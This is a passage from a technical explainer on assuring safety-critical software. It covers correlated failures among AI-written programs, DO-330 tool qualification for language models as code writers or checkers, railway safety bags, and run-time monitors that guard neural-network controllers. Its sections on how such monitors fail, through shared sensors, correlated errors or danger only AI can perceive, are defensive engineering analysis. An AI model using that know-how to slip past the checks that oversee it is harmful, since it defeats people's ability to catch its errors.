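| Students at two universities (Knight–Leveson) | 27 | 0.0007 | 0.00004 |
| Students at four universities (NASA) | 20 | 0.006 | 0.0002 |
| AI coding agents | 48 | 0.00039 | 0.00013 |

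Voting greatly reduced the average failure probability in the Knight–Leveson data, but if the programs had failed independently, the average would have been about 0.000001, some forty times lower still. In the AI experiment, a single bad program accounted for more than half of all failures, and voting easily corrects for a program like that. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs, probably because at least two of the programs shared the circle mistake.

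*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range of tasks, with 12 AI models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement it would have achieved if the programs had failed independently, and less than 30% when the same model had written all five.

### What separation can and cannot do

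Separation is good at catching mistakes that only one party makes. One Knight–Leveson program failed 1,297 times because its programmer typed the wrong index in a list of coordinates, and a second programmer is unlikely to make the same slip. Littlewood and colleagues describe an experiment with commercial programmers in which adding a second version masked about 70% of the first version's failures. Such gains are averages, however, and some groups of three Knight–Leveson programs were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

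Keeping a producer and a checker separate does not justify multiplying their failure rates. If each fails on one in 1,000 inputs, the rate at which both fail on the same input could be anywhere from zero to one in 1,000, and only evidence about the pair can narrow that range. The same applies to dissimilar software tools under DO-330 and to AI models that check one another.

The pair could be tested directly as one system, but by the calculation that Littlewood and colleagues give, showing with 99% confidence that a system fails no more than once in a million demands would take about 4.6 million demands without a failure. US aviation rules effectively require catastrophic failures to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence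 at such low failure rates.

Separating the software teams can also make errors in the requirements harder to catch. Boeing decided against separately written programs for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted their conversations with the system engineers. Those conversations are an important defence against such errors, which every version would otherwise share. Airbus did use separately written programs in the flight controls of its A320, although regulators did not rely on this when they certified the aircraft.

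## Qualifying a checking tool for aircraft software under DO-330

Developers of aircraft software have to review and test their work extensively, and much of this checking is repetitive enough for a program to do. Before relying on such a program, a developer must *qualify* it by showing, for one particular project, that it gives at least as much confidence as the work it replaces. DO-330, which accompanies the aircraft software standard DO-178C, sets out the method. RTCA in the United States published both documents in December 2011, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, published identical versions under other numbers.

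The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises the two standards, which are not law, as one acceptable way to satisfy US airworthiness regulations. A company may propose another way, but if it chooses this one, it must follow it in full.

### Independence in DO-178C

DO-178C sorts software into levels by the worst effect a fault could have on the aircraft. A separate safety assessment determines the level. Each level has a list of objectives, which are results the developer must demonstrate, such as source code that complies with its requirements. The developer must achieve some of these objectives "with independence".

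| Software level | Worst effect of a fault | Objectives | Objectives needing independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |

(Level E software cannot affect safety and has no objectives.)

In DO-178C, independent verification means that someone other than an item's developer checks it. For quality assurance, independence also includes the authority to ensure that faults are corrected. The verification requirement is weaker than the three-part independence of IEEE 1012, because two programmers who share an office, a manager and a budget can meet it by checking each other's code.

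Under this definition, a tool can also replace the second person if its check is equivalent to the one a person would have made. A programmer working on level A software can therefore check their own code with such a tool instead of giving it to a colleague.

The biggest change for checkers comes between levels C and B. All five objectives that need independence at level C concern quality assurance, such as auditing whether the team followed its plans. Level B adds 13 that concern verification, which are listed in *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study of the reasoning behind both standards. These objectives include checking that the requirements are accurate and consistent, that the source code complies with them, and that the tests have exercised each decision in the code.

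### When a tool needs qualifying

A tool needs qualifying if it eliminates, reduces or automates a process that DO-178C requires and nobody verifies its output. *FTP1055 Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), a paper from the standards' user group, the Forum for Aeronautical Software, gives the compiler as an example of a tool that usually doesn't need qualifying. A faulty compiler could do great harm, because it translates source code into the instructions that run on the aircraft. But the developer then tests those instructions thoroughly, which verifies the compiler's output.

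Checkers can rarely avoid qualification this way. A reviewer can read the code a generator produces, but the only way to confirm a checker's report of no errors is to repeat the check, in which case the tool saves no work. A developer who relies on a checker's clean result therefore almost always has to qualify the checker. Qualification is not required if the developer runs the checker only as an extra precaution and still does all the required work by other means.

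### Three criteria and five levels

DO-178C sets the rigour of qualification by asking what harm a faulty tool could do. It has three criteria:

- *Criterion 1*: the tool's output becomes part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error. A program that generates source code is the usual example.
- *Criterion 2*: the tool automates a check and could miss an error, and the developer also uses its results to justify dropping or reducing some other work.
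- *Criterion 3*: the tool could miss an error, but the developer claims credit only for the check that it performs.

The criterion and the software level together determine the tool qualification level (TQL), which ranges from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. The FAA's 2013 circular *Airborne Software Assurance*, which the 2017 circular replaced, lists the same combinations.

| | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
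|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1: could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2: could miss an error, and replaces other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3: could miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

The same program can fall under criterion 2 or criterion 3, depending on what the developer claims for it. For example, a static analyser, which examines source code without running it, might search level A code for places where the software could read past the end of a list. If the developer drops only the manual review for these errors, criterion 3 applies and TQL-5 is enough. Testers will still feed the software out-of-range values, so they may catch errors the analyser missed.

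Suppose the developer also drops those tests, arguing that the analyser has already ruled the problem out. The program and the code are unchanged, but an error that the analyser misses now has one fewer chance of being caught. Criterion 2 therefore applies, so the analyser needs TQL-4.

Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*, a consultant's guide to the standard, explains the stricter level in terms of filters. DO-178C relies on several overlapping checks to catch errors, and a criterion 2 claim removes one of them. (The guide attributes the removal to "criteria 3" at this point. It then says that such tools need a higher level than a classic verification tool, which is true only of criterion 2, so this is probably a slip.)

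TQL-4 requires a description of everything the tool does and evidence that it does it, which the vendor of a commercial tool may be unable or unwilling to supply. In that case, the developer can use TQL-5 and keep the tests. Pothon also suggests starting at TQL-5 and keeping records. If the tests never find an error that the analyser missed, the developer can cite those records to argue for TQL-4 and drop the tests. This argument is weak if the code contained hardly any errors of this kind, because the tests would then have found nothing even if the analyser were useless.

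### What the developer has to show

Qualification starts from the *tool operational requirements*, a document in which the tool's user states what the tool must do on this project. DO-330 then has seven objectives for the user, T0-1 to T0-7. Here they are applied to the analyser when it replaces only part of the manual review.

| Objective | What the user must show | For the static analyser |
|---|---|---|
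| T0-1 | Whether the tool needs qualifying, and at what level | It replaces part of a code review, so it needs TQL-5 |
| T0-2 | Operational requirements for the tool | It must report every access that could go past the end of a list |
| T0-3 | Correct installation where the team will use it | The chosen version is on the project's computers |
| T0-4 | Requirements that are complete, accurate, verifiable and consistent | TQL-5 does not include this objective |
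| T0-5 | That the installed tool complies with its requirements | It reports errors that testers have planted in sample programs |
| T0-6 | That the requirements are right for the credit claimed | They cover every kind of access that a reviewer would have examined |
| T0-7 | That the tool meets the project's needs when run | It works on code typical of the project |

T0-5 is verification and provides evidence that the checker is sound. T0-6 and T0-7 are validation and concern whether the specification matches what the project needs. DO-178C leaves the validation of an aircraft's software requirements to the engineers responsible for the whole system. A tool has no such engineers, so DO-330 requires its user to validate its requirements.

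TQL-5 has 14 objectives in all, six from this table and eight others, which Holloway and Graydon set out:

- Two concern configuration control. The team must identify the exact version of the tool and its documents, and archive them so that it can retrieve them later.
- Two concern quality assurance. An independent reviewer confirms that the team followed its plans and that the finished package conforms to them.
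- Four concern the certification authority. The developer keeps in contact with it, agrees how to demonstrate compliance, submits the evidence, and analyses the tool's known problems.

The analysis of known problems can reduce what a developer may claim. If the vendor reports that the analyser misses errors in code that uses a certain kind of pointer, the team has to ban such pointers or keep reviewing them by hand. Pothon concedes that the analysis may be difficult without information from the vendor.

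None of the 14 objectives requires evidence of how the developer built the tool. The Forum for Aeronautical Software calls this "a full black box approach". The 76 objectives at TQL-1 do require that evidence. TQL-4 adds planning, detailed tool requirements and tests against those requirements. At TQL-3, the developer must also show that the tool's design and source code are satisfactory and that tests have run every statement. TQL-2 adds tests of both outcomes of every decision and requires independence for 16 of the TQL-3 objectives. At TQL-1, tests must show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself, and 11 more objectives require independence.

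The developers of a TQL-1 or TQL-2 tool should not write its test cases for T0-5, according to the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1041 Independence Meaning* (2024).

A team may use other tools to build or test the tool it is qualifying, which could lead to an endless series of qualifications. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1009 Qualification of Tools Used to Develop or Verify a Software Tool* (2017) explains where the series stops. If a helper tool could insert an error into the main tool and nobody verifies its output, the helper tool needs the same TQL as the main tool. If it could only miss an error, it needs TQL-5. Tools that help to qualify a TQL-5 tool need no qualification.

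A team can reuse a tool's qualification evidence on a new project without further work only if the tool's version, requirements and environment are unchanged and the project needs the same TQL or a less strict one. If only the environment changes, for example because the team buys new workstations, it can usually reassess the tool without the vendor's help.

### A language model that writes level A code

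Suppose a developer wants a language model to write level A source code from detailed written requirements. The code will run on the aircraft, so the model meets criterion 1 and would need TQL-1 if nobody verified its output. The model probably could not qualify at that level. Developers of a conventional code generator can write down each of its fixed translation rules as a requirement and test it, but a language model has no such list of rules. Running every statement of the software that executes the model would also reveal little, because the model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers set in training.

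The developer can instead leave the model unqualified and verify its output. *Dissimilar tools* (Pothon, 2015) covers a very similar case, in which a checker screens the output of an unqualified code generator for level A software. If the developer claims credit only for checks on the source code, the checker needs TQL-5. The developer therefore qualifies the checker instead of the generator, which reduces the number of objectives from 76 to 14.

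FAQ D.7, in an appendix to DO-330, gives advice on using a qualified tool to check the output of an unqualified one, but adds no requirements. According to the entry, the developer should consider how the checker is set up, whether the unqualified tool could interfere with it, whether one mistake could affect both tools, and whether the checker covers every objective that applies to the output.

Coverage is the hardest of these. DO-178C has six objectives for source code at level A, and Pothon assesses how far an automatic checker could satisfy each.

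| The source code must | What an automatic checker can do |
|---|---|
| Comply with the detailed requirements | Satisfy this, if it detects both wrong code and undocumented functions |
| Comply with the software architecture | Satisfy this, if it detects every departure, including in the flow of data |
| Be verifiable | Satisfy this, if the team has written clear rules |
| Conform to coding standards | Satisfy this for the rules that it checks |
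| Be traceable to the requirements | Detect requirements that the code leaves out, though a person should also review the generator's log |
| Be accurate and consistent | Satisfy this in part, since running time, memory use and some arithmetic need further analysis or tests |

The first row is especially difficult with a language model. A conventional generator always produces the same code for the same design element, so a checker can report an error whenever the code differs from the expected sequence. A language model might write the same function correctly in dozens of ways, so a checker that compared its code with a template would have a very high false rejection rate. A better checker would have to establish what the code does, and the team would need to write the requirements in a mathematical form that a program can analyze.

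Pothon reports that developers have successfully used automatic checking for configuration files and databases, whose correct contents are easy to define in advance. For source code that implements functions, teams generally combine several tools with manual review. An AI that fills in a table of airport data would be much easier to check under DO-330 than one that writes a flight control program.

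The developer would still have to do all the testing, although the checker saves some of the work of reviewing code. A team can sometimes claim that a code generator's qualification tests replace part of the testing of the aircraft's own software, but this requires the generator itself to be qualified, however good the checker is.

FAQ D.7 suggests having separate people, who may belong to the same organisation, develop the checker under a separate process so that one mistake doesn't affect both tools. For the same reason, it suggests a different technical approach, as when someone solves an equation by one method and checks the answer by another. Pothon adds that the tools should not share components such as code libraries. A team that had the same language model write both the code and the checker would struggle to follow either of the FAQ's suggestions. In the Knight–Leveson experiment,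 programmers on opposite sides of the United States made the same mistakes, which is a good reason to trust a different approach more than separate people.

Qualification at TQL-5 also doesn't establish the checker's false acceptance rate. The tests for T0-5 show that the checker detects the kinds of error named in its requirements, but not what share of the model's errors it would miss. A developer could estimate the rate by planting errors. If the checker caught 299 out of 299, the developer could be 95% confident that it missed fewer than 1% of such errors. But this estimate would apply to the model's errors only if the planted ones resembled them, and a team that plants errors by hand will tend to plant the kinds people make.

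In Tan's small wing-spar study of October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote one program to generate the spar's geometry, without seeing the checker that would test it. The result passed all 23 deterministic checks at the first attempt. Tan had already tried the checker on 32 cases, including deliberately damaged versions of a correct program, and it gave the right decision on each. These trials resemble the evidence for T0-5, but they were not formal tool qualification. There was little independence, because Tan designed the study, reviewed the checker's code and made the engineering judgements. One accepted program also does not show how often the AI errs.

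The later stages of the same study exposed a gap in a specification. Tan had approved a rule for measuring stress that allowed for a misleading peak where the spar is clamped at its root, but the analysis also showed a peak at the tip, where the load enters, which the rule did not cover. The calculated stress at the tip rose from 182.6 to 246.5 megapascals when Tan used a finer mesh, so the figure had not settled. It was still far below the limit of 469 megapascals, but the evaluating program withheld a pass because Tan had decided in advance that a stress figure must settle before it can count. The question then went to a person.

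### Using two dissimilar tools

Running two different tools and comparing their results does not replace qualification, according to the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1018 DO-330/ED-215 Section 11.5 Dissimilar Tools* (2017). Some developers have asked whether it could, and Section 11.5 of DO-330 gives the impression that it can by naming dissimilar tools as an example of an alternative method. A second tool may change which tools need qualifying and at what level, but the developer must still meet the objectives for that level.

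Pothon had earlier tried to work out what those changes would be. The user group could not agree on Pothon's proposals, which remain one consultant's opinion, and dropped the subject. Under criterion 3, at least one of the two checkers must still reach TQL-5, because unqualified tools earn no credit, even when two are used. Under criterion 2 at levels A and B, two dissimilar checkers at TQL-5 might replace one at TQL-4. That would help a developer whose vendors will not release their development records, though few commercial tools are of this kind.

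A developer could also have two language models write the same function and let a program compare the versions. Pothon's analysis of paired code generators applies here. Agreement does not show that either version complies with the requirements or the coding standards. If both versions contain the same misinterpretation of a requirement, the comparison will not detect it. The second model and the comparison program form one checker, and the developer has to show that it detects every relevant kind of error. Pothon found that writing the requirements for such a checker could be harder than for a code generator, and judged the benefits of dissimilar tools generally very low.

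In practice, some projects have won acceptance for using two unqualified file-comparison programs instead of one qualified program. Such programs are simple and very widely used, and Pothon doubts that qualification tests would find errors that years of use had not.

### Could a language model be the checker?

A language model that reviews code can miss an error but cannot insert one, as long as people or other tools make any corrections. If the developer claims credit only for that review, criterion 3 applies and the model needs TQL-5, even for level A software. The 14 objectives for TQL-5 require no evidence about the tool's development, so the inability to fully explain a neural network is not in itself an obstacle. The tool is also compared with the process it replaces, which here is review by a person who gets tired and overlooks things. If a model caught more planted errors than experienced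 reviewers did, a developer could reasonably argue that it gives at least equivalent confidence.

The main difficulty is generalising from the tests. When a conventional analyser detects one example of an error, its developers can usually explain why it will detect others of the same type. A language model may catch an error in one function and miss the same error after someone renames the variables. A user could write an operational requirement such as "report every departure from the detailed requirements", but no manageable set of tests would show that the model meets it.

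Configuration control is a more practical problem, because the team has to identify and archive the version it tested. It can do this if it holds the model's files, but not if it reaches the model over the internet and the supplier may alter or withdraw it. With a model whose files it holds, the team can also adjust the settings to make the answers more repeatable.

The checker's independence is also doubtful if another language model wrote the code. Tan cites research that found substantially correlated errors across more than 350 language models, and highly correlated errors among the more accurate ones, even those from different companies. The checker might then easily catch a set of planted errors that includes few of the ones that matter.

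These objections are stronger for broad reviews than for narrow ones. A developer might be able to qualify a fixed model to check that every function has a comment naming the requirement it implements, since the tool's task is clear and a test set can cover most variations. Qualifying a model to review flight control code for correctness would be much harder. Qualification under Criterion 2 at levels A and B also looks infeasible, because TQL-4 requires a description of everything the tool does.

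A developer can avoid qualifying the model by using it as an extra reviewer and claiming no certification credit for it. People still do all the required reviews, and any error the model finds is a gain. Alternatively, the model could produce a mathematical proof that the code is correct, and the developer could qualify a small conventional program that checks the proof.

### Tool classes for cars and industrial equipment

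The road vehicle standard ISO 26262 classifies tools in a similar way. The developer assesses whether a faulty tool could introduce an error or fail to detect one, and how likely the rest of the development process is to prevent or reveal the tool's mistake. These assessments determine the *tool confidence level* (TCL). A tool is TCL1, and needs no qualification, if it can do no such harm or if the process is very likely to catch its mistakes. TCL2 and TCL3 apply when the process is less likely to catch them. The developer can then qualify the tool through evidence from past use, an assessment of the vendor's development process, validation tests, or development under a safety standard. The recommended methods depend on how dangerous a failure of the vehicle's software would be.

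IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, sorts tools by what they do. A class T1 tool contributes nothing to the running software, a T2 tool can fail to reveal a defect, and a T3 tool can introduce one.

| Tool | DO-178C, level A | ISO 26262 | IEC 61508 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text editor for planning documents | No qualification | TCL1 | T1 |
| Static analyser that replaces part of a review | TQL-5 | TCL1 to TCL3, depending on later checks | T2 |
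| Compiler whose output the team tests thoroughly | No qualification | TCL1, if tests are very likely to reveal its errors | T3 |
| Code generator whose output nobody checks | TQL-1 | TCL3 | T3 |

ISO 26262 can be stricter than DO-178C about checkers. If no later step would reveal the errors a checker missed, ISO 26262 gives the checker TCL3, the same level as an unchecked code generator. DO-178C never puts a checker above TQL-4, on the reasoning that a missed error does harm only if someone has already made one. That reasoning is weaker when the work being checked comes from a language model that makes errors regularly.

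The Forum for Aeronautical Software warns that IEC 61508 uses "qualification" for a level of quality that a tool reaches before anyone uses it, whereas in aviation the word always refers to a particular project. A vendor's certificate under one standard may be useful evidence under another, but it is not sufficient on its own.

### A checker that runs in flight

A checker that runs on an aircraft in flight is airborne software, not a DO-330 tool. Its developers must assign it a software level based on what could happen if it failed, and then satisfy DO-178C. If it contains machine learning, they will also have to consider newer guidance such as ED-324, which is still a draft.

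The two kinds of checker fail differently. Pothon points out that many tool failures cannot harm anyone. If a code generator crashes in the office, it produces no file, and the team has to fix the generator before any software reaches the aircraft. If a checker crashes in flight, the aircraft may keep flying without it, or the checker may block a command that the pilot needs.

Suppose a company has qualified a program at TQL-5 to check flight plans during development, and wants to install it in the cockpit to check new plans in the air. If a missed error could be catastrophic, the company would have to satisfy the 71 objectives for level A. The 14 objectives it satisfied for TQL-5 would contribute little, because they didn't involve examining the program's design or source code.

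### Objections to the standard

Drone manufacturers have complained that qualification restricts their choice of tools and holds back innovation. The Forum for Aeronautical Software replies that DO-330 makes the process "look more daunting than it is". Most tools need only TQL-5, many need no qualification, and a developer can always verify a tool's output instead. Vendors also sell packages of ready-made evidence.

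That answer is fair for ordinary checkers but less convincing for commercial tools that need TQL-4 or above, because the developer depends on records that only the vendor has. The packages also have limits. Rapita Systems, which sells them, notes that vendors generally do not qualify every feature of a tool, and the user still has to show that the tool suits the project.

A deeper objection is that much of the evidence concerns how people worked rather than whether the tool is correct. Most of the 62 objectives that TQL-1 adds to TQL-5 are about plans, standards, reviews and records, and a team can meet all of these and still produce a faulty tool. Holloway and Graydon tried to reconstruct the argument that links the objectives of DO-178C to the conclusion that the software is acceptable. They repeatedly found no stated reason why a given set of objectives should be enough. The committee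 that wrote the standard had tried to supply a full rationale, but its members disagreed about why the objectives were necessary, even though they agreed that nearly all of them were.

One reply to this objection is that testing alone cannot demonstrate the very low failure rates that aviation needs, so some evidence about the process is also needed. The objection also has less force for checkers than for code generators, because TQL-5 mainly requires testing what the tool does where the team will use it. Holloway and Graydon themselves considered the main arguments in DO-178C generally adequate in the abstract. Whether those arguments hold for a particular product depends on what its requirements and test results contain. Holloway and Graydon also saw some wisdom in the FAA's practice of approving software only as part of a specific product.

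## Checkers that run in service: a railway interlocking and aircraft run-time assurance

A checker that works while trains are running or an aircraft is flying counts as operational software, not as a DO-330 tool. Austrian railways have used such a checker since 1989, in a signalling system called ELEKTRA. In the aircraft version, called *run-time assurance*, a simple monitor watches a complex function and switches to a backup before the aircraft reaches a situation from which it cannot recover. Both designs have attracted new interest because they might allow neural networks to be used in safety-critical systems without proof that the networks are reliable.

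### ELEKTRA and its safety bag

A railway *interlocking* prevents dangerous combinations of signals and points, the movable rails that send a train onto one track or another. If a train has a clear signal across a junction, the interlocking must keep the points still and hold conflicting trains at red. Alcatel Austria, the country's main supplier of signalling equipment, began developing an electronic interlocking in 1985 (Kantz and Koza, 1995, *The ELEKTRA railway signalling system*).

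ELEKTRA, a railway interlocking, has two software channels. When a signaller requests a route, the main channel works out which points to move and which signals to clear. The other channel, the *safety bag*, is a rule-based program with its own specification. Points and signals change only if both channels agree. The main channel is the producer and the safety bag is the checker. The decision is committed when the points start to move, or when a driver passes the cleared signal.

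Suppose a signaller requests a route through some points while the last carriages of another train are still on them. The main channel should wait. If a fault makes it order the points to move at once, the safety bag can reject the order under a rule such as "never move points under a train". The safety bag does not have to find a route itself, and it would accept a needlessly slow one because that breaks no safety rule.

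IEC 61508 lists the safety bag as a technique, and its 2000 edition defined it as "an external monitor, implemented on an independent computer to a different specification" (IEC, 2000). The monitor serves only to ensure that the main computer performs "safe, not necessarily correct, actions". If the main computer starts to enter a hazardous state, one of the two computers must return the system to a safe state. Under the standard, the safety bag's own hardware and software should also meet the appropriate safety integrity level (SIL), which ranges from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest.

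A safety bag differs from N-version programming in having its own specification, whereas all the versions in N-version programming are written from the same one. IEC warns that N-version programming does not avoid errors in interpreting the specification, but it recommends the safety bag against faults in both the specification and the code. Listing what must never happen is also a different task from planning a route, so the two channels are less likely to have the same hard cases. They can still fail together if both rely on the same train-detection equipment and it reports an occupied track as empty, because both will then approve a route that could cause a collision.

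When the channels disagree, the points stay where they are and the signal stays red. This works because a railway has a safe state, which is to stop the trains. IEC likewise says that diverse programs can be required to agree completely if the system has a safe state, and that other systems need a majority vote or some other way of choosing an answer. But if an interlocking blocks movements for long, staff have to authorise trains by hand, with less protection against their own mistakes.

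Alcatel also wanted trains to keep running when a computer broke down. ELEKTRA therefore uses triplicated computers and can recover a failed one without interrupting the service. Triplication protects against hardware faults but not against a programming error that all three copies share, so ELEKTRA also needs two different channels.

The first ELEKTRA went into operation in 1989, and about 15 were running by 1995. In January 2002 Alcatel delivered one with 188 sets of points to the marshalling yard at Wels and called it the largest electronic interlocking in operation in Austria, according to Progressive Railroading's *Austrian Railways selects Alcatel for electronic interlocking system* (2002). Thales later sold the system under its own name. Thales' *LockTrac 6111 ESTW L90*, a product page that also covers ELEKTRA, lists it at SIL 4, the highest safety integrity level, and still describes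 two different software channels.

This record of use doesn't show how many wrong commands the safety bag has stopped. It also could not have established SIL 4, which for a system in continuous use means less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. Even if all 15 early installations had run for the full six years to 1995 without such a failure, that would total only about 790,000 hours. The SIL 4 claim has to rest mainly on the design and on analysis of the software.

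### The Simplex design

An aircraft in flight has no equivalent of a red signal. If a monitor rejects a command, something else has to fly the aircraft. The usual solution is the *Simplex architecture*, which *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) divides into these parts:

- The *complex function* proposes commands. It can be a neural network, an elaborate control program or a human pilot.
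- The *backup* continuously computes a safe command.
- The *monitor* looks for an approaching breach of a safety limit.
- The *switch* sends either the complex function's command or the backup's to the controls.

ASTM F3269, a 2017 industry standard for unmanned aircraft, endorses guarding a complex function in this way. *Certified Control* (2021) describes the same approach in the Boeing 777, which runs a complex controller alongside a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The secondary controller keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design.

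The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still succeed. Engineers therefore work out a *recovery region*, the set of states from which the backup can always keep the aircraft safe, and the monitor switches at its boundary. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes a practical test in which the monitor calculates what would happen if the complex function kept control for one more interval and the backup then took over. If the aircraft could become unsafe at any point, the complex function does not get the extra interval.

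Here is a simplified version for an aircraft flying towards a hillside. Let *d* be the distance to the hill, *v* the closing speed, Δ the time until the monitor's next check, *T* the time the backup needs to turn the aircraft away, and *m* a margin for errors. The monitor accepts a command only if

d ≥ v × (Δ + T) + m

The formula is cautious because it assumes the aircraft keeps closing at full speed throughout the recovery. Suppose the monitor checks ten times a second (Δ = 0.1 s), recovery takes 4 seconds and the margin is 100 metres.

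| Distance to the hill | Closing speed under the proposed command | Distance required | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 200 m/s | 920 m | Accept |
| 1,000 m | 250 m/s | 1,125 m | Switch to backup |
| 920 m | 200 m/s | 920 m | Accept |
| 900 m | 200 m/s | 920 m | Switch to backup |

In the first two rows, the aircraft is at the same distance, but it is safe to continue and unsafe to accelerate, so the monitor has to check the proposed command as well as the aircraft's position. In the last row, the backup takes over with 900 metres left, which is the 800 metres it needs plus the 100-metre margin.

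The guarantee depends on an accurate value for *T*. In the original design, engineers must also prove in advance that the backup can recover from every state in the region, which rules out many effective controllers because nobody knows how to construct such a proof for them. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces this proof with checks during operation. Such a design can keep the most recent recovery plan that passed the check and carry it out if a later proposal fails. In one case study, neural networks controlling simulated groups of F-16s occasionally issued unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions. That proof assumes the aircraft move as the checker's model predicts.

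### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The best-known run-time monitor in service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began fitting to its F-16s in 2014 to keep pilots from flying into the ground. The complex function it monitors is the pilot. The system predicts the aircraft's path, compares it with a stored terrain map and, if a crash is imminent, rolls the wings level and pulls up hard. It then returns control to the pilot. By the early 2020s, the Air Force credited it with saving more than ten pilots, including some who had blacked out during tight turns.

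Pilots would not tolerate a system that often took the controls during deliberate low flying, so the designers ranked their aims in this order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, avoid collisions. Under the formula above, the example monitor acts about 900 metres from the hill, so a pilot who intends to pull up at 700 metres would set it off on every run. If the backup could recover in 2 seconds and the margin were 50 metres, the monitor would not act until 470 metres, and the pilot would never notice it. A more powerful recovery manoeuvre therefore reduces nuisance activations without reducing protection, and Auto GCAS pulls about five times the force of gravity.

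The number of saves shows that the system works, but it gives neither a false acceptance rate nor a false rejection rate.

Auto GCAS also has an advantage that a monitor for AI might lack. The things that make a pilot lose consciousness have almost nothing in common with the things that cause errors in the system's terrain map. If a neural network navigated by the same map as the monitor, an error in the map could send the aircraft towards a hill and also prevent the monitor from reacting.

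### Why the monitor needs the higher assurance level

If a neural network flew an aircraft without protection, and its errors could be catastrophic, its developers would have to assure it to level A, which nobody knows how to do for a large network. With a monitor, an unsafe command reaches the controls only if the network issues it and the monitor fails to block it. If designers can show that the two parts are independent, ARP4754, the standard for developing complete aircraft systems, allows them to assure one to level A and the other to no lower than level C.

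It makes sense to give the monitor level A, because it is simple enough for engineers to examine completely. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, show how much such an examination adds to testing. If a system has run for *n* hours without failing and engineers know nothing else about it, it has only about an even chance of surviving another *n* hours. If they were already 95% confident from examining the design that it had no faults, they can expect roughly another 10*n* hours without a failure. Engineers do not have this understanding of a neural network, so the same hours of testing justify less confidence in it.

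A simple monitor also permits a calculation that the Knight–Leveson results rule out for two ordinary programs. Bloomfield and Rushby note that a guard which is probably free of faults can support very strong claims about the whole system. Let *p* be the probability that the complex function issues an unsafe command on a given flight, and *q* the probability that the monitor contains any relevant fault at all. A monitor without faults stops every unsafe command. Now assume the worst about a faulty monitor, which is that it fails whenever the complex function does. Then

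P(unsafe command gets through) ≤ p × q

The multiplication is valid here because *q* is the probability that the monitor has a fault, not the rate at which it fails. Whether the monitor has a fault does not vary from one flight to the next. If the complex function issues an unsafe command on 1 flight in 1,000 and engineers are 99% confident that the monitor has no faults, an unsafe command should reach the controls on at most 1 flight in 100,000.

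That is a hundred times better than the complex function alone, but still far from aviation's target for catastrophic failures. To reach one in a billion with the same monitor, the complex function would have to err on no more than one flight in 10 million. The value of *q* is also a judgement, because nobody can measure it directly, and engineers who are too optimistic about one part may be too optimistic about the other.

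The monitor can cause harm even when the complex function is working correctly. An unnecessary sudden pull-up could injure people on board or cause a collision with another aircraft in formation. The monitor's assurance level therefore has to reflect the worst effect of an unnecessary intervention as well as a missed one. The assurance levels of the backup and the switch also have to reflect the worst effects of their failures, since a stuck switch would prevent the backup from taking over even if the monitor worked perfectly.

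All these arguments depend on the complex function and the monitor not failing for the same reason. Designers usually have to examine at least four things the two might share.

| Shared item | How one fault could defeat both | What designers can do |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | An altitude reading that is too high leads both to accept a dangerous dive | Give the monitor its own sensors, or assure the shared ones to the monitor's level |
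| Power | One electrical fault disables the complex function, the monitor and the backup | Use separate supplies |
| Requirements | Both specifications leave out the same hazard, such as cables strung across a valley | Have different people analyse the hazards for the monitor |
| Timing | The complex function overloads a shared processor and the monitor runs late | Use separate processors, or reserve time for the monitor |

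Each check the example monitor misses lets the aircraft travel another 20 metres, so five missed checks in a row use up the whole margin. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* points out that Simplex guarantees safety only if the monitor and backup run correctly in every cycle, and that the original design protects only against faults in the complex function. Sensor errors use up the same margin. If the measured distance is 150 metres too long, the backup takes over with 750 metres left instead of the 800 it needs.

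### When the monitor cannot perceive the danger

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, argue that engineers should treat AI components as untrusted black boxes and check them from outside while they run. They prefer this to making the AI itself trustworthy, an approach they think rarely produces credible assurance. Their longer report gives the example of an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a certain volume of airspace. However complicated the AI is, an ordinary navigation system can tell whether the aircraft is about to leave that airspace, and an ordinary guidance system can turn it back.

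The approach can fail when only AI can recognise the danger. A self-driving car has to find pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles in its sensor data, and then choose a safe path between them. Conventional software can check the path against a list of nearby objects. But if AI produced the list and left out a pedestrian, the checker will approve a path through that person.

A fatal crash in Arizona shows how this could happen. On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving car hit a pedestrian walking a bicycle. The car's radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software changed its classification several times between vehicle, bicycle, "other" and unknown, and never established where the pedestrian was heading. A monitor that relied on the same predictions would probably have found no collision to prevent. The car's manufacturer had fitted emergency braking, but Uber's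 system disabled it when in control of the car.

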